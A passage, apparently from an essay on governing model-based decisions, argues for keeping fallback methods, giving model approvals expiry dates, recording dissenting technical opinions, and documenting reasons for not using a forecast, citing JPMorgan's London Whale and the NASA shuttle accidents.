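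A fallback works only if the organisation keeps the people and equipment to run it. A company that replaces all its weld inspectors with a neural network will have nobody to inspect the welds if the network starts to fail. Running the old method on a small share of cases would keep it available and let the organisation continue to compare the two methods.

Whoever can refuse approval also needs the power to withdraw it later. At JPMorgan, reviewers approved the London Whale model on a condition that nobody enforced. Giving the approval an expiry date would help, because the model's supporters would have to show they had met the conditions. NASA recommends, but doesn't require, that reports to decision-makers include dissenting technical opinions. Organisations should require this for dangerous decisions, since engineers had raised doubts before both shuttle accidents.

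A decision not to use a forecast also needs a written reason, with an estimate of the harm from continuing to use the old method. Without that estimate, the decision will seem harmless to the person making it, even when it harms patients or workers.
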